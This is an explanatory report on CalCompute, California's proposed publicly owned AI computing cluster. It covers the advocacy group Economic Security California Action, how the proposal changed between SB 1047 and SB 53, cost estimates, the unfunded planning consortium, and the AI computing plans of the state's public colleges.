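# Economic Security California Action and CalCompute, California's proposed public AI computing cluster

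## The organisation behind the proposal and the computing power it wants to share

CalCompute is a proposed cloud computing cluster, a large set of linked computers that users reach over a network. The public would own it, and researchers, startups and public bodies would use it for work on artificial intelligence. Nobody has built it. State law would place it at the University of California if possible. In late November 2026 the university was still only considering AI data centres of its own and had made no formal proposal, according to KQED's *Why California's Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers*.

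California does have a law, SB 53 of 2025, that provides for a 14-member consortium to write a plan for the cluster. Officials and campaigners often call the cluster, the plan and the consortium all "CalCompute", which makes the project look further along than it is. For example, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, his office announced a "consortium, called CalCompute" (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

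### Economic Security California Action

Economic Security California Action, which has campaigned for the cluster since February 2024, belongs to a national network whose main causes are cash payments to households and limits on corporate monopoly. The network's charity, the Economic Security Project, takes tax-deductible donations. Its advocacy arm, Economic Security Project Action, is a 501(c)(4), the American tax category for "social welfare" organisations. These may lobby much more freely than charities, but their donors get no deduction. The California group is an affiliate of the advocacy arm, according to its press release launching the campaign, *Landmark CA legislation would create 'public cloud' allowing equitable AI access* (2024).

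Economic Security Project Action reported in its tax return for 2024, reproduced on the website Siviq, that it launched the affiliate to champion "cash policies" and challenge "corporate consolidation". The California work is older than the affiliate. ProPublica's *Economic Security Project Action Inc* lists Teri Olle, who directed the group through both CalCompute bills, as California campaign director in the 2020 accounts.

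Neither parent is large. Economic Security Project Action took in $4.6 million in 2024, nearly all of it donations, up from $2.5 million the year before. The charity took in $14.6 million, according to ProPublica's *Economic Security Project Inc*. It is impossible to work out how much of this went on CalCompute. The advocacy arm reported spending $1.8 million on campaigns in 2024, but that figure also covers its work on tax credits in other states and in Washington. It paid outside lobbyists only $40,000. By comparison, Economic Security Project's *Building a Tech Economy That Works for All Californians*, an agenda published in April 2026, puts the amount that major Silicon Valley players are spending on California politics at more than $39 million.

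The charity and the advocacy arm are legally separate but operate almost as one. Natalie Foster is president of both, and Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, chairs both boards. The advocacy arm gave the charity $482,279 in grants in 2024 and owed a related party another $754,681 at the end of the year. It reported almost $1.5 million in pay and benefits but no employees, which suggests that the charity employs the staff and charges the advocacy arm for their time. The two organisations together paid Olle about $179,000 before benefits.

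Olle began her career as an attorney, then moved into advocacy, working on bans on toxic chemicals and pesticides, hunger, and women's representation in politics, according to the programme notes for *Will Newsom Veto the AI Safety Bill?*, a 2024 interview on the podcast Computer Says Maybe. By the summer of 2026 she was a vice president of the network. The California team is small. Economic Security Project's *A bold economic agenda for the Golden State* names seven people, four of them with "California" in their job titles. One is Kat Phan, the research and policy manager, who before the AI campaign worked on the problem of low-income Californians not claiming tax credits they are owed. Her profile also appears on the website of the UC CalCompute Coalition, a group of University of California students, alumni and faculty that campaigns for the cluster independently of the state.

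### Cash, monopolies and cheap insulin

Most of the network's work is unrelated to AI. It is best known for its work on guaranteed income, which is regular cash payments with no conditions. It worked with Michael Tubbs, then mayor of Stockton, on what it describes as the first such trial led by an American mayor, and it counts 130 trials since, more than 30 of them in California. It also says it helped triple two state tax credits for low-income families in 2019. It is working with Los Angeles County on a scheme in which officials contact eligible families and refer them to local organisations for free help with their tax returns.

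The other half of its programme is about corporate power, and CalCompute comes from this half. The network helped to set up the California Antimonopoly Table, a coalition that opposes corporate concentration. In 2025 it backed AB 325, a ban on software that lets competing companies coordinate their prices. Economic Security California Action's *Statement from Teri Olle on Proposals to Democratize AI* (2025) records that Olle was in Sacramento for both causes on April 8 of that year, when she was to testify for AB 325 and a committee was due to pass SB 53.

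The April 2026 agenda shows how wide the programme has become. It backs the COMPETE Act, which would let California act against a single dominant firm. The state's main antitrust law dates from 1907 and covers only collusion between two or more companies. The agenda also backs the BASED Act, which would stop the largest digital platforms from favouring their own products, and a ban on surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to charge customers different prices for the same goods. It calls for full funding for CalCompute, and for the repeal of every tax break for data centres on the ground that households pay for the industry through their electricity bills. A public cluster would also need a data centre and a grid connection, and the agenda does not address who should pay for them.

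CalRx, which the network promotes but did not create, is the programme most like CalCompute. Through it, California brings low-cost medicines to market itself instead of only regulating what drug companies charge. The 2026–27 budget contains $18.4 million for CalRx insulin and $15.5 million for epinephrine pens and tuberculosis drugs, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *General Fund Discretionary Spending in the 2026‑27 Spending Plan* (2026). Olle and her colleagues want the state to supply computing power in the same way. The approach is similar, but the comparison makes the job look easier than it is. A state can sell much the same insulin for years, while a computing cluster becomes outdated within a few years of its purchase and somebody has to pay for the next one.

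### An antimonopoly group in a safety campaign

Economic Security California Action co-sponsored SB 1047, the first bill to include CalCompute. Staff of the California Legislature later summarised the bill's chief purpose as preventing catastrophic harm from the most powerful AI models. Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

In the US Congress, a co-sponsor is a legislator who signs on to a colleague's bill. In California, the term usually means an outside organisation that helps draft a bill, finds witnesses for it and gathers support, but has no vote. The legislator who carries the bill is its author. Both senses appear in records of SB 53. The Senate's floor analysis, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's "source". A public listing of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No.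 53* (2025) gives its sponsors as two Democratic legislators.

Encode and the Secure AI Project work on AI policy and safety, whereas Olle's group came to AI through concern about market power. It regards AI as the next market that a few companies may close off, and its website refers to "Big Tech 2.0". In the February 2024 press release, Olle objected that "a handful of corporate actors" dominate the AI market and that people with good ideas in science or medicine cannot get the computing power to pursue them. She did not mention catastrophe. ABC 10 Sacramento's *State lawmaker proposes publicly owned 'CalCompute' for AI innovation* (2024) reports her complaint that for-profit companies make nearly all the decisions about large models. When Economic Security Project Action described SB 1047 in its tax return, it put the public computing power first and the "common sense safety guardrails"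 second, while most press coverage emphasised the guardrails. In January 2025, Foster complained that the proposal had been "hidden in the bill".

The group did care about safety rules. When Newsom signed SB 53, Olle praised its transparency and safety standards in Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025). She also connected the two halves of the first bill by arguing that AI built to serve the public, rather than to win a market, would itself be a safeguard against abuse. But she meant the use of technology to amass power and profit. A sponsor worried about catastrophe is concerned about a model that helps someone make a weapon, or one that its developers cannot control, and public ownership of the machines does little to prevent either.

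The two interests can conflict. Someone who thinks powerful models are dangerous may prefer that few people be able to build them, while the case for CalCompute is that more people should be able to. The notes to Olle's podcast interview include the question of whether "more compute" is "really what we want right now". In practice, the conflict depends on the size of the cluster. A modest cluster would let universities study and adapt existing models without giving anyone the means to build more powerful ones.

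### What the cluster would contain

Compute is the industry's word for processing power. CalMatters' *If California actually wants to lead on AI* (2025), the commentary in which Foster made her complaint, likens it to a highway system, the infrastructure that everyone needs before they can go anywhere. It consists of data centres full of specialised chips. The most common type in AI is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Engineers designed it to draw images on screens, which requires a great many simple calculations at once, and an AI model needs much the same kind of arithmetic. A single GPU can run a small model. For larger work, engineers use fast connections to link hundreds or thousands of GPUs into a cluster, which behaves like one machine. A cluster that people use remotely is called a cloud cluster.

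AI models use compute both when they are trained and when they are run. A model is a very large collection of numbers, and training finds good values for them. The developer feeds in huge quantities of text or other data, measures how far the model's output is from the desired output, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. For the largest models, this takes tens of thousands of GPUs or more, working together for weeks or months. Running a model means using the finished numbers to answer a question. A single answer needs very little compute, but a popular service has to produce millions of them. Researchers can also fine-tune a model that somebody else has trained, which means training it a little further for a particular purpose. This takes a small fraction of the compute used in the original training.

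Supporters have tended to promise the most expensive of these. The podcast notes describe CalCompute as access to the power needed to train state-of-the-art models, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, promised in 2024 that startups and community groups could take part in developing "large-scale AI systems". The law doesn't specify how many chips the cluster should have or how much it should cost. A cluster that could run and fine-tune existing models would be useful to many university laboratories, and would cost much less than one that could train a rival to the leading commercial systems.

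SB 53's CalCompute section, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, calls for a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform", with people to operate it and train its users. Most users of AI instead rent computing power by the hour from a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They can stop whenever they like, but the company sets the price and the terms. An owner pays for the chips, the building, the electricity and the staff, whether or not anyone is using the machines. A programme that gave researchers vouchers for Amazon's servers would be public compute in the broad sense, since the public would pay for it, but it would not meet SB 53's description. The April 2026 agenda makes the same criticism of existing federal programmes, which pay for researchers' time on Amazon's and Google's machines, and adds that renting costs far more than owning.

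Whether owning is cheaper than renting depends mostly on how busy the machines are. Suppose a machine's purchase price, spread over its working life, comes to *c* dollars an hour, power and staff add *o* dollars an hour, and people use the machine for a fraction *u* of the time. Each hour of useful work then costs (*c* + *o*)/*u*. If a comparable machine rents for *p* dollars an hour, owning is cheaper only when *u* is greater than (*c* + *o*)/*p*. With invented figures of $1.50 an hour to own and $3 to rent, owning is cheaper once the machine is busy more than half the time. University clusters with long queues are easily busy enough, but a cluster that the state bought before it knew who would use it might not be.

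### A public option that needs a budget

Advocates call CalCompute a public option, meaning a service that government provides alongside private ones. Foster compares it to the US Postal Service. Anyone can send a parcel by post or use a private carrier, and the private carriers stay in business but must compete with a service that is not run for profit. She expects CalCompute to complement private providers in the same way.

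The Postal Service is an imperfect comparison because it accepts a parcel from anyone who pays the postage. A cluster has a fixed number of chips, and SB 53 calls for a process to decide "which users and projects will be supported". The public library, mentioned in the notes to Olle's interview, is a closer comparison because its books are free to borrow but copies are limited. Much of a public option's value therefore depends on who chooses the users and projects.

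CalCompute also depends on money. The California Legislature can pass a law that creates a body and leave the funding for later. The funding comes through an appropriation, a grant of money that the Legislature usually makes in the annual budget. Some laws, including the CalCompute section of SB 53, take effect only if the money is granted. Under the section's first subdivision, a consortium "is hereby established", but under its last, the whole section becomes operative only once there is an appropriation for it. Until then, nobody has a duty to appoint the consortium's members. Another California commission exists on the same terms, under Public.Law's *Government Code section 8010.5*.

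In the spring of 2026, the UC CalCompute Coalition reported that the consortium still had no members and could have none without an appropriation. The Legislative Analyst's list that shows $33.9 million for CalRx has no line for CalCompute, although it covers only discretionary spending from the state's General Fund. Meanwhile, a private nonprofit has taken the name CalCompute. In a mid-2026 appeal for donations, the nonprofit said it was "not a government agency" and was writing the report SB 53 calls for. The law assigns that report to the consortium, though the nonprofit may well produce a useful study.

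## The first version, in SB 1047 (2024)

CalCompute first appeared near the end of SB 1047, a long bill about dangerous AI models that Scott Wiener introduced on February 7, 2024. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024) is the version that both houses passed. Its main part covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The Attorney General could have sued developers who broke the rules. Economic Security California Action co-sponsored the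 bill with two groups focused on safety, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, a youth-led group later renamed Encode. The Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the nonprofit behind a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

### From a cluster to a plan for one

The February 7 text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) made the Department of Technology, which oversees the state's computer projects, responsible for CalCompute. The August text moved that responsibility to a new consortium in the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), which includes the department.

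| | As introduced, February 2024 | As passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Department of Technology, through consultants | A 14-member consortium in GovOps |
| What they deliver | A cluster, with annual progress reports | A framework report on how to create a cluster |
| Main purpose | Research into the safe deployment of large models, and "equitable innovation" | Research that benefits the public, and wider access to compute |
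| Who chooses the people | The department | The GovOps secretary (eight members), the leader of each house (three each) |
| Deadline | None | January 1, 2026, for the report |
| Home of the cluster | Not specified | University of California, "to the extent possible" |

The biggest change was in what the bill required. Under the February text, the department's consultants were "to create" a cluster, though they were also to work out a plan, and the text specified no size, budget or launch date. The consortium would only have had to submit a report, after which the Legislature would have had to decide whether to build anything.

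The cluster's stated purpose moved away from safety between February and August. In February, its "primary focus" included research into the "safe and secure deployment" of large models, which gave safety groups a reason to want it. By August, "safe" was one of four adjectives for the AI it should advance, along with "ethical, equitable, and sustainable", and the two specific aims were public benefit and access. A startup with a medical idea would have fitted the August wording much more easily. The August version also dropped the consultants' duty to find a way to judge which uses were appropriate and to reduce the harm that projects might do later. The consortium would still have had to recommend a process for choosing users and projects.

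The August text also dropped some of the antimonopoly language. The February text had called for an analysis of "dominant cloud providers", including each one's computing power and pricing, but the August text called only for a "landscape analysis" of California's cloud infrastructure. It covered more fully what CalCompute would cost the state to build and maintain, and who might pay, which the February text had barely addressed.

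The mix of people shifted towards labour and the public sector. The department's consultants were to include people from national laboratories and public universities, along with professional associations or private companies, whereas the consortium's members were to come from universities and laboratories, labour organisations, consumer and public interest groups, technical experts and state departments. Private companies were no longer a category, although a technical expert could presumably work for one. The consortium also had to recommend ways for CalCompute to use existing public employees. The governor appoints the GovOps secretary, who would have chosen eight of the 14 members, so the administration would have controlled the majority.

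Both texts required a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform" and staff to run it and train its users, and both made the whole section inoperative without an appropriation in a budget act. The funding condition made the August deadline hard to meet. A bill signed in September 2024 would normally have taken effect in January 2025, and the next annual budget was due that June. Unless the Legislature found money sooner, the state would have had about six months to appoint 14 people and produce a study of the costs, governance, users and workforce of a cluster that had not yet been designed.

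### The university and the donors

The idea of putting the cluster at a university came up in the Assembly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on June 18, lists changes that Wiener had agreed to keep working on. One was to place CalCompute "in California's university system, rather than in the Department of Technology". The committee moved the proposed AI safety regulator out of the department but left CalCompute there for the time being.

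The July 3 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) still gave the job to the department. The August 19 amendments changed that and also replaced the cluster with a plan. Wiener had committed to the "university system", which could have meant the California State University or the community colleges. The amendments named the University of California, but they only required the consortium to make "reasonable efforts" to put the cluster there. The wording may be soft because the state constitution leaves most of the university's affairs to its regents.

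The power to accept gifts also moved, from the department, which in February could take private donations, grants and local funds, to the University of California, which in August could take private donations for CalCompute if it became the host. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and supported the bill, had warned against relying on such money in comments included in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for an April 2 hearing. The institute predicted that the donations would probably come from the large technology companies the bill was meant to regulate, and it asked for limits on donors' influence and priority for public funds. The committee's staff shared this concern and suggested stronger transparency rules to keep the industry from co-opting the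 project.

The final text dealt with only part of this. The consortium would have had to describe any proposed partnership or contract with a private organisation and show that the cluster would still be fully owned and, where possible, based within the university. But the bill set no limit on what a company could give or ask for in return, a gap that mattered because the project had no budget.

### An estimate without any chips

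The only detailed cost estimate dates from August 7, less than two weeks before the amendments. It comes from the Assembly Appropriations Committee, whose analysis is among the legislative records collected in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). The Department of Technology told the committee what it would need "to establish and operate CalCompute":

| | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $508,000 (two temporary positions) | $3.7 million (16 more positions) |
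| Outside consultants | $6 million | $3 million |
| Training state employees in generative AI | $1 million | $700,000 |
| Total | About $7.5 million | $7.4 million |

The estimate covers only people, with no line for chips, a building or electricity, which are most of the cost of a large cluster. At roughly $30,000 for a leading GPU in 2024, the entire first-year sum of $7.5 million would have bought about 250 GPUs, with nothing left for servers to house them. The figures are best read as the cost of an office that plans and manages a cluster, which is far less than the cost of CalCompute itself.

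The department also expected trouble hiring AI specialists. It told the committee that private employers often paid them two or three times what the state did, and could add bonuses and shares. It had therefore budgeted heavily for consultants, and it warned that they might cost even more if the state did not pay to train its own employees. A university would have some of the same difficulty, although it already employs computer scientists and runs research machines.

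After the August amendments, a general warning replaced the estimate. Assembly staff wrote that the consortium and its framework would put "potentially significant" additional pressure on the state's General Fund, even though GovOps would not have to act until the Legislature provided the money. The Appropriations Committee's analysis cited a Legislative Analyst's Office forecast of deficits in the tens of billions of dollars over the next several years. The expected deficits probably made a plan easier to pass than a cluster, though the staff analyses do not give them as the reason for the change.

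### The rules on prices

CalCompute was one of two measures against concentration in the original bill, and the other would have regulated private companies' prices. Anyone selling access to a model covered by the bill, or to a large computing cluster, would have had to publish a "transparent, uniform" price schedule and avoid "unlawful discrimination or noncompetitive activity" when deciding what to charge or whom to serve. Amendments in the spring would have let cluster operators give free or cheaper access to public bodies, universities and noncommercial researchers.

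The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff presented CalCompute and the pricing rules as responses to the same imbalance. They cited a Washington Post report that Meta was aiming to acquire 350,000 GPUs, while Stanford University's Natural Language Processing Group had 68 for all its work. This compares a whole company with a single research group, but the report's broader figures also show a gap. Industry produced 32 significant machine learning models in 2022, and academics produced three. CalCompute would have given people outside the large companies another source of computing power, and the pricing rules would have changed the terms on which those companies sold it to them.

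Economic Security California Action argued for the pricing rules before the committee. It said that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to two of the most expensive things an AI business needs, cloud computing power and large models. It argued that the three companies could offer favoured firms better deals than others because they also owned businesses that supplied or competed with their customers. The argument is strongest for cloud computing. It is less direct for models, because two of the three leading examples that the committee's staff named, GPT-4 and Claude 3, came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both were independent in name but depended heavily on the big cloud companies for money and computing power.

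The rules would have applied only to clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. In 2024, reaching that capacity took tens of thousands of the best chips, so a modest state cluster would have fallen well below the threshold. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at full capacity, would have needed 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform the 10^26 operations at which the bill's safety rules began.

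It is less clear how much the rules would have helped a small company. A seller would have had to charge a uniform price "at a given level of quality and quantity", so it could still have offered bulk discounts, which startups seldom buy enough to get. The wording also covered the "purchase of access", which would not obviously include a company's use of its own machines. A cloud provider could therefore have kept its best chips for its own AI products and offered all outside customers equally poor terms. Still, a published price list would have let a startup see whether a rival of the same size was getting a better deal, and under the July text the Attorney General could have sued over a violation.

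The final bill left out the pricing rules, which were still in the July 3 version as section 22605. Its text skips from section 22604 to section 22606, and the Assembly's summary of the August 19 version does not list the rules. This was a substantial loss for an antimonopoly group, because the rules would have bound private companies without any appropriation, while the remaining plan for a public cluster depended on one.

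### A popular section in an unpopular bill

Hardly any of the debate over SB 1047 was about CalCompute. About three of the 38 pages in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis deal with market concentration, the cluster and the pricing rules. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected to vague duties, heavy penalties and conflict with federal policy. Supporters and opponents argued over whether the dangers were real and whether a developer should be responsible for what other people did with its model.

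The Senate Judiciary Committee and the Assembly privacy committee quoted no opposition arguments against the cluster. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that called the bill's dangers "speculative fiction", commended the inclusion of CalCompute. It also used the concentration argument against the rest of the bill, claiming that the safety rules would entrench the largest developers by favouring models built on top of existing ones. The Future of Life Institute, which wanted CalCompute to succeed, criticised it most sharply.

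This goodwill is weak evidence of support for a public competitor. CalCompute imposed no duties on companies, had no funding and might never have been built. Chip makers and cloud companies could also have hoped to sell to it. Opposition might change once a state cluster had a budget and began taking customers from private providers.

Its supporters were also slow to adjust their claims. The staff summary in the Assembly's analysis of the August 22 version describes "a framework to create a public cloud computing cluster". But in the same document, Wiener still promises that the bill will promote the AI industry "by establishing CalCompute", the wording he had used in the spring, when the bill did provide for a cluster.

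In May, the Senate voted 32 to 1 for a version of the bill in which the Department of Technology would create the cluster. The Assembly passed the version with the consortium on August 28, by 48 votes to 16 in the count recorded that night, and the Senate accepted the changes the next day.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. A California governor can veto individual spending items but has to accept or reject the rest of a bill as a whole, so the veto blocked CalCompute along with the safety rules. In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that the bill regulated models based on their cost and size rather than the risks of how people used them. He did not mention CalCompute.

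## The second version, in SB 53 (2025), and what became of it

Scott Wiener brought CalCompute back in 2025, the year after the veto. His new bill, SB 53, began in January as a statement of intent that named a subject but contained no rules. By spring he had added the plan for CalCompute and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. These were the bill's only two subjects for a few months, because it left out the safety duties that Newsom had objected to.

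Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53 with Encode Justice and the Secure AI Project, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for an August 20 hearing. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, Chamber of Progress and TechNet, opposed the bill. The analysis does not give their reasons, and Chamber of Progress had praised CalCompute the year before, so they may not have opposed the cluster itself.

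### From two subjects to three

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced a working group of experts to help California develop "workable guardrails" for AI. The group published its final report in June 2025. Wiener then added transparency rules for developers of the most powerful models to SB 53, and by mid-July these rules made up most of the bill.

It is not clear whether the experts supported a public cluster. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations said that the bill drew on the group's recommendations, modified parts of SB 1047 and suggestions from others. The committee's staff named some of the report's subjects (transparency, the reporting of harmful incidents, and how to decide which companies to regulate) but did not mention public computing. SB 53 opens with 16 findings, one of which credits the group with "sound principles", but none makes a case for public computing. CalCompute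 did not originate with the group, since it was in SB 1047 before the group existed.

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, the same threshold as SB 1047. They must publish basic information about each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

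The safety rules changed a good deal in the bill's last weeks. The July version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030 and allowed penalties of up to $10 million. The signed law has no audit requirement and a much lower maximum penalty. By contrast, the signed law keeps every feature of the CalCompute plan that the committee's staff described in August.

### What section 11546.8 requires

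The CalCompute part of SB 53 is section 11546.8 of the Government Code. It closely follows the plan that both houses had passed in August 2024, with the deadline a year later. The consortium has to design the cluster, and GovOps has to send the design to the Legislature by January 1, 2027. This framework report must contain seven elements:

1. a survey of California's public, private and nonprofit cloud computing
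2. the cost to the state of building and maintaining CalCompute, with possible sources of money
3. a structure for governing and operating it
4. rules for its use, including a process for choosing users and projects
5. an analysis of the state's technology workforce and fair ways to strengthen it
6. a detailed description of any proposed deal with a company or other private organisation
7. ways to give priority to existing public employees

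The rules for use will largely determine whom the cluster helps. Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (2025), which appeared two weeks after the signing, describes two researchers who might benefit from public computing. Stella Biderman's organisation, EleutherAI, runs on grants and donated cloud services. It built its own models from scratch to study how to stop a model from giving users instructions for a bioweapon. Hanna Hajishirzi works with the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI on models whose data and workings are open to other researchers, and she wants more than a few universities and nonprofits to be able to do such work. But she is a professor at the University of Washington, and section 11546.8 does not specify whether people outside California could use the cluster. The consortium would have to decide whether a state should pay for research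 that benefits everyone, wherever the researcher works.

The consortium would have 14 members:

| Seats | Members | Who appoints them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The University of California, other research institutions and national laboratories | GovOps secretary |
| 4 | Experts in technology and AI | GovOps secretary |
| 3 | Labour organisations whose workers AI affects | Speaker of the Assembly |
| 3 | Ethicists, consumer advocates and other public interest groups | Senate Rules Committee |

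Members would receive expenses but no pay. The section doesn't name a chair, set a deadline for the appointments, or reserve a seat for startups, although wider access for small companies is one of the main arguments for the cluster. The University of California will probably be better represented. The consortium must make "reasonable efforts" to place CalCompute at the university, so the university's representatives could help write the terms on which their employer would run it.

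The rules on private money are the same as in the 2024 version. The university may accept donations of any size if it becomes the host, and the consortium has to describe private deals only if it proposes them. The consortium dissolves when GovOps submits the report, so it would no longer exist by the time a donor approached the university.

The Legislature would then have to act a second time, because Section 11546.8 doesn't assign anyone to build the cluster or authorize spending on it. Even the planning can't start until the Legislature appropriates money "in a budget act, or other measure". The 2024 version required a budget act, but SB 53 added "or other measure", so the Legislature could also fund the consortium through an ordinary bill.

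The law names CalCompute, lists a few requirements that any future version should meet, such as public ownership, and sets out a procedure for planning it. The Legislature can start that procedure by funding it. Until then, even the consortium exists only in the text of the law. Economic Security California Action has claimed that the law creates CalCompute, but it does not create the cluster itself.

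### The price of a plan

GovOps estimated in the summer of 2025 that the planning would cost $2.5 million. This would cover expert contractors, infrastructure planning, and staff to do the research and write the report. GovOps could not break the figure down for the Assembly Committee on Appropriations, but it expected to rely on contract workers because the deadline was short. The committee's staff gave a wider range, from the high hundreds of thousands of dollars to the low millions. Members' expenses would add tens of thousands of dollars at most.

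This is a third of what the Department of Technology had wanted for its first year under SB 1047, mainly because it covers only a single report. The plan would take only about one dollar in every 100,000 of California's General Fund spending for 2026–27, which the Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report 2026-2027 Budget* (2026) puts at $251.5 billion.

The committee's staff described the university's costs of operating the cluster as "unknown but potentially significant" and noted that donations might cover part of them. The staff could hardly have been more precise, because nobody had decided how large the cluster should be. A legislator voting for the $2.5 million would therefore be paying to find out how large a much greater cost would be. That may explain some reluctance to start, although no legislator is on record as giving this reason.

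### Money, members and the report

SB 53 contains no appropriation, so its funding has to come from elsewhere. The first full state budget after the signing was the Budget Act of 2026, which runs from July 2026 to June 2027. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Budget Act of 2026* (2026), a summary dated June 26, names five Senate bills from the current or earlier sessions whose costs the budget would cover. SB 53 is not one of them, but the summary gives the five as examples.

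The August 26 list from the Legislative Analyst's Office is stronger evidence. It has no line for CalCompute, but it has four for the GovOps secretary, the largest of them $4 million for an education programme, and 25 for the University of California. It includes items as small as $200,000, so a new $2.5 million grant from the General Fund would probably have appeared, though a grant from one of the state's special funds would not. The budget did fund small projects, including $5.3 million for stadium lighting at UC Berkeley, more than twice the cost of the CalCompute plan.

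But the list doesn't settle the consortium's funding for 2026–27. On September 1, six days after the list's date, both houses passed AB 113, which the California Legislature's *Budget Act of 2026* (2026) sets out in full. The bill amends the June budget across dozens of departments, including part of the GovOps secretary's budget and several parts of the university's. It includes $30 million for work on quantum technologies and deep space research, so advanced technology could attract state money in a difficult year. The evidence supports only the conclusion that the consortium probably had no General Fund money in the budget as of late August 2026. Its funding after September 1 remains uncertain, and the words "or other measure" mean that the money could also come through a bill outside the budget.

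The evidence on appointments is older and comes from a campaign group, the UC CalCompute Coalition, which said in May 2026 that the consortium had no members. The Legislature had not yet passed the 2026–27 budget, and members may have been appointed since.

California keeps an online register of the reports that its agencies owe the Legislature. On August 7, 2026, the entry for CalCompute, *Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, listed a due date of January 1, 2027 and showed no filing, which was to be expected nearly five months before the deadline. The entry itself is not a sign of progress, because the register lists the date in the statute whether or not the section is in force.

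In early December 2026, the reporting deadline is less than a month away. If the Legislature has not appropriated any money, GovOps can miss the deadline without breaking the law, because the section that requires the report takes effect only with an appropriation. If the money came later, the section would take effect with its deadline already past, and the Legislature would presumably set a new one. Newsom's successor will present the revised budget in May 2027, and the new governor's GovOps secretary will fill any of the eight seats that are still empty.

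### A private version of the report

Meanwhile, the UC CalCompute Coalition has privately begun the work that the law assigns to the consortium. According to its *Coalition Research*, it is organising its own research around the seven elements of the framework report, and in May 2026 it listed this work as in progress. It is also campaigning for the appropriation and inviting applications from people who want it to nominate them for any of the 14 seats, though it has no power to appoint anyone.

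The names are easy to confuse, especially because a private nonprofit calling itself CalCompute says that it is also writing the report. Neither group is the state consortium. A private report would not meet GovOps's duty to the Legislature, and the group writing it would not have to include labour representatives or describe its dealings with companies. It could still save the consortium some work, for example by surveying the state's existing computing, which is much the same job whoever does it. But choosing users and dividing costs are political decisions, on which a campaign group has no special authority.

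### The colleges' own machines

Meanwhile, California's public colleges are pursuing AI computing of their own. Whalen (2026), in *Why are California universities building data centers?*, writes that universities across the state are building data centers, but in the CalMatters story he summarises, the college systems are only considering it. In that story, republished by inewsource as *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026), California State University mentioned only "initial conversations" with the University of California and the community colleges.

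The community colleges have gone furthest, with a request for $21 million in the 2027–28 state budget. The California Community Colleges' *The Future of Learning and Generative Artificial Intelligence Budget Request* divides this into a single payment of $9 million for hardware and $12 million every year. The hardware would be suited to running models rather than training them. It would join CENIC AIR, an existing network of AI machines, and all 116 colleges could use it. Spitalniak (2026) reported in September, in *California Community Colleges wants AI funded to tune of $195M*, that the colleges want $195 million in all for AI, including this request.

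CENIC AIR already does some of what CalCompute's supporters want. CENIC, a nonprofit that runs a data network for California's schools and universities, operates it with the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) at UC San Diego. Each college buys and owns its machines, while CENIC and SDSC do the specialised work of running them. In March 2026 the network had 1,044 GPUs and hardware at more than 20 campuses, according to SDSC (2026). Unlike CalCompute, it is a working cluster, though its machines are scattered across the state and serve colleges rather than startups.

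The colleges mainly want to depend less on commercial chatbots. Craig Hayward, who advises the community colleges on AI, worries that student data could leak from a company's systems even when the contract bars the company from training on it. Whalen quotes him as saying that in-house tools would give colleges "end-to-end control". The colleges also expect to save money, and the request promises similar work at "a fraction of the cost of commercial solutions".

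That promise is plausible but hard to check. The University of California's previous contract with OpenAI set a minimum price of $10 per user per month, inewsource reports. At that price, $12 million a year would buy ChatGPT for 100,000 people, and the community colleges have many times that many students. But the request includes no estimate of how many people the new hardware could serve at once, or of how its models would compare with ChatGPT. The University of California is keeping open the option of buying from OpenAI. In the same week that the story about its plans for in-house AI appeared, it had a new agreement with the company, but the purchase terms were still not final.

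The request also gives a rough idea of why CalCompute's running costs matter. Over five years the colleges would spend $9 million on hardware and $60 million on everything else, including power, staff, maintenance and training. A cluster for researchers would divide its spending differently, because it would have more expensive chips and fewer users to train. Even so, if a donor gave the machines, the University of California would still have to pay large running costs every year.

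Neither the community colleges' request nor Whalen's article links these plans to CalCompute. The colleges are asking for money under Proposition 98, the state's guaranteed minimum funding for schools and community colleges, which is separate from the university's budget. Granting the request would not activate section 11546.8 unless the Legislature also said the money was for that purpose. If the consortium ever meets, its survey of existing computing would have to include CENIC AIR, and expanding that network might be cheaper than starting a new one.

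## Can public computing power counter private concentration?

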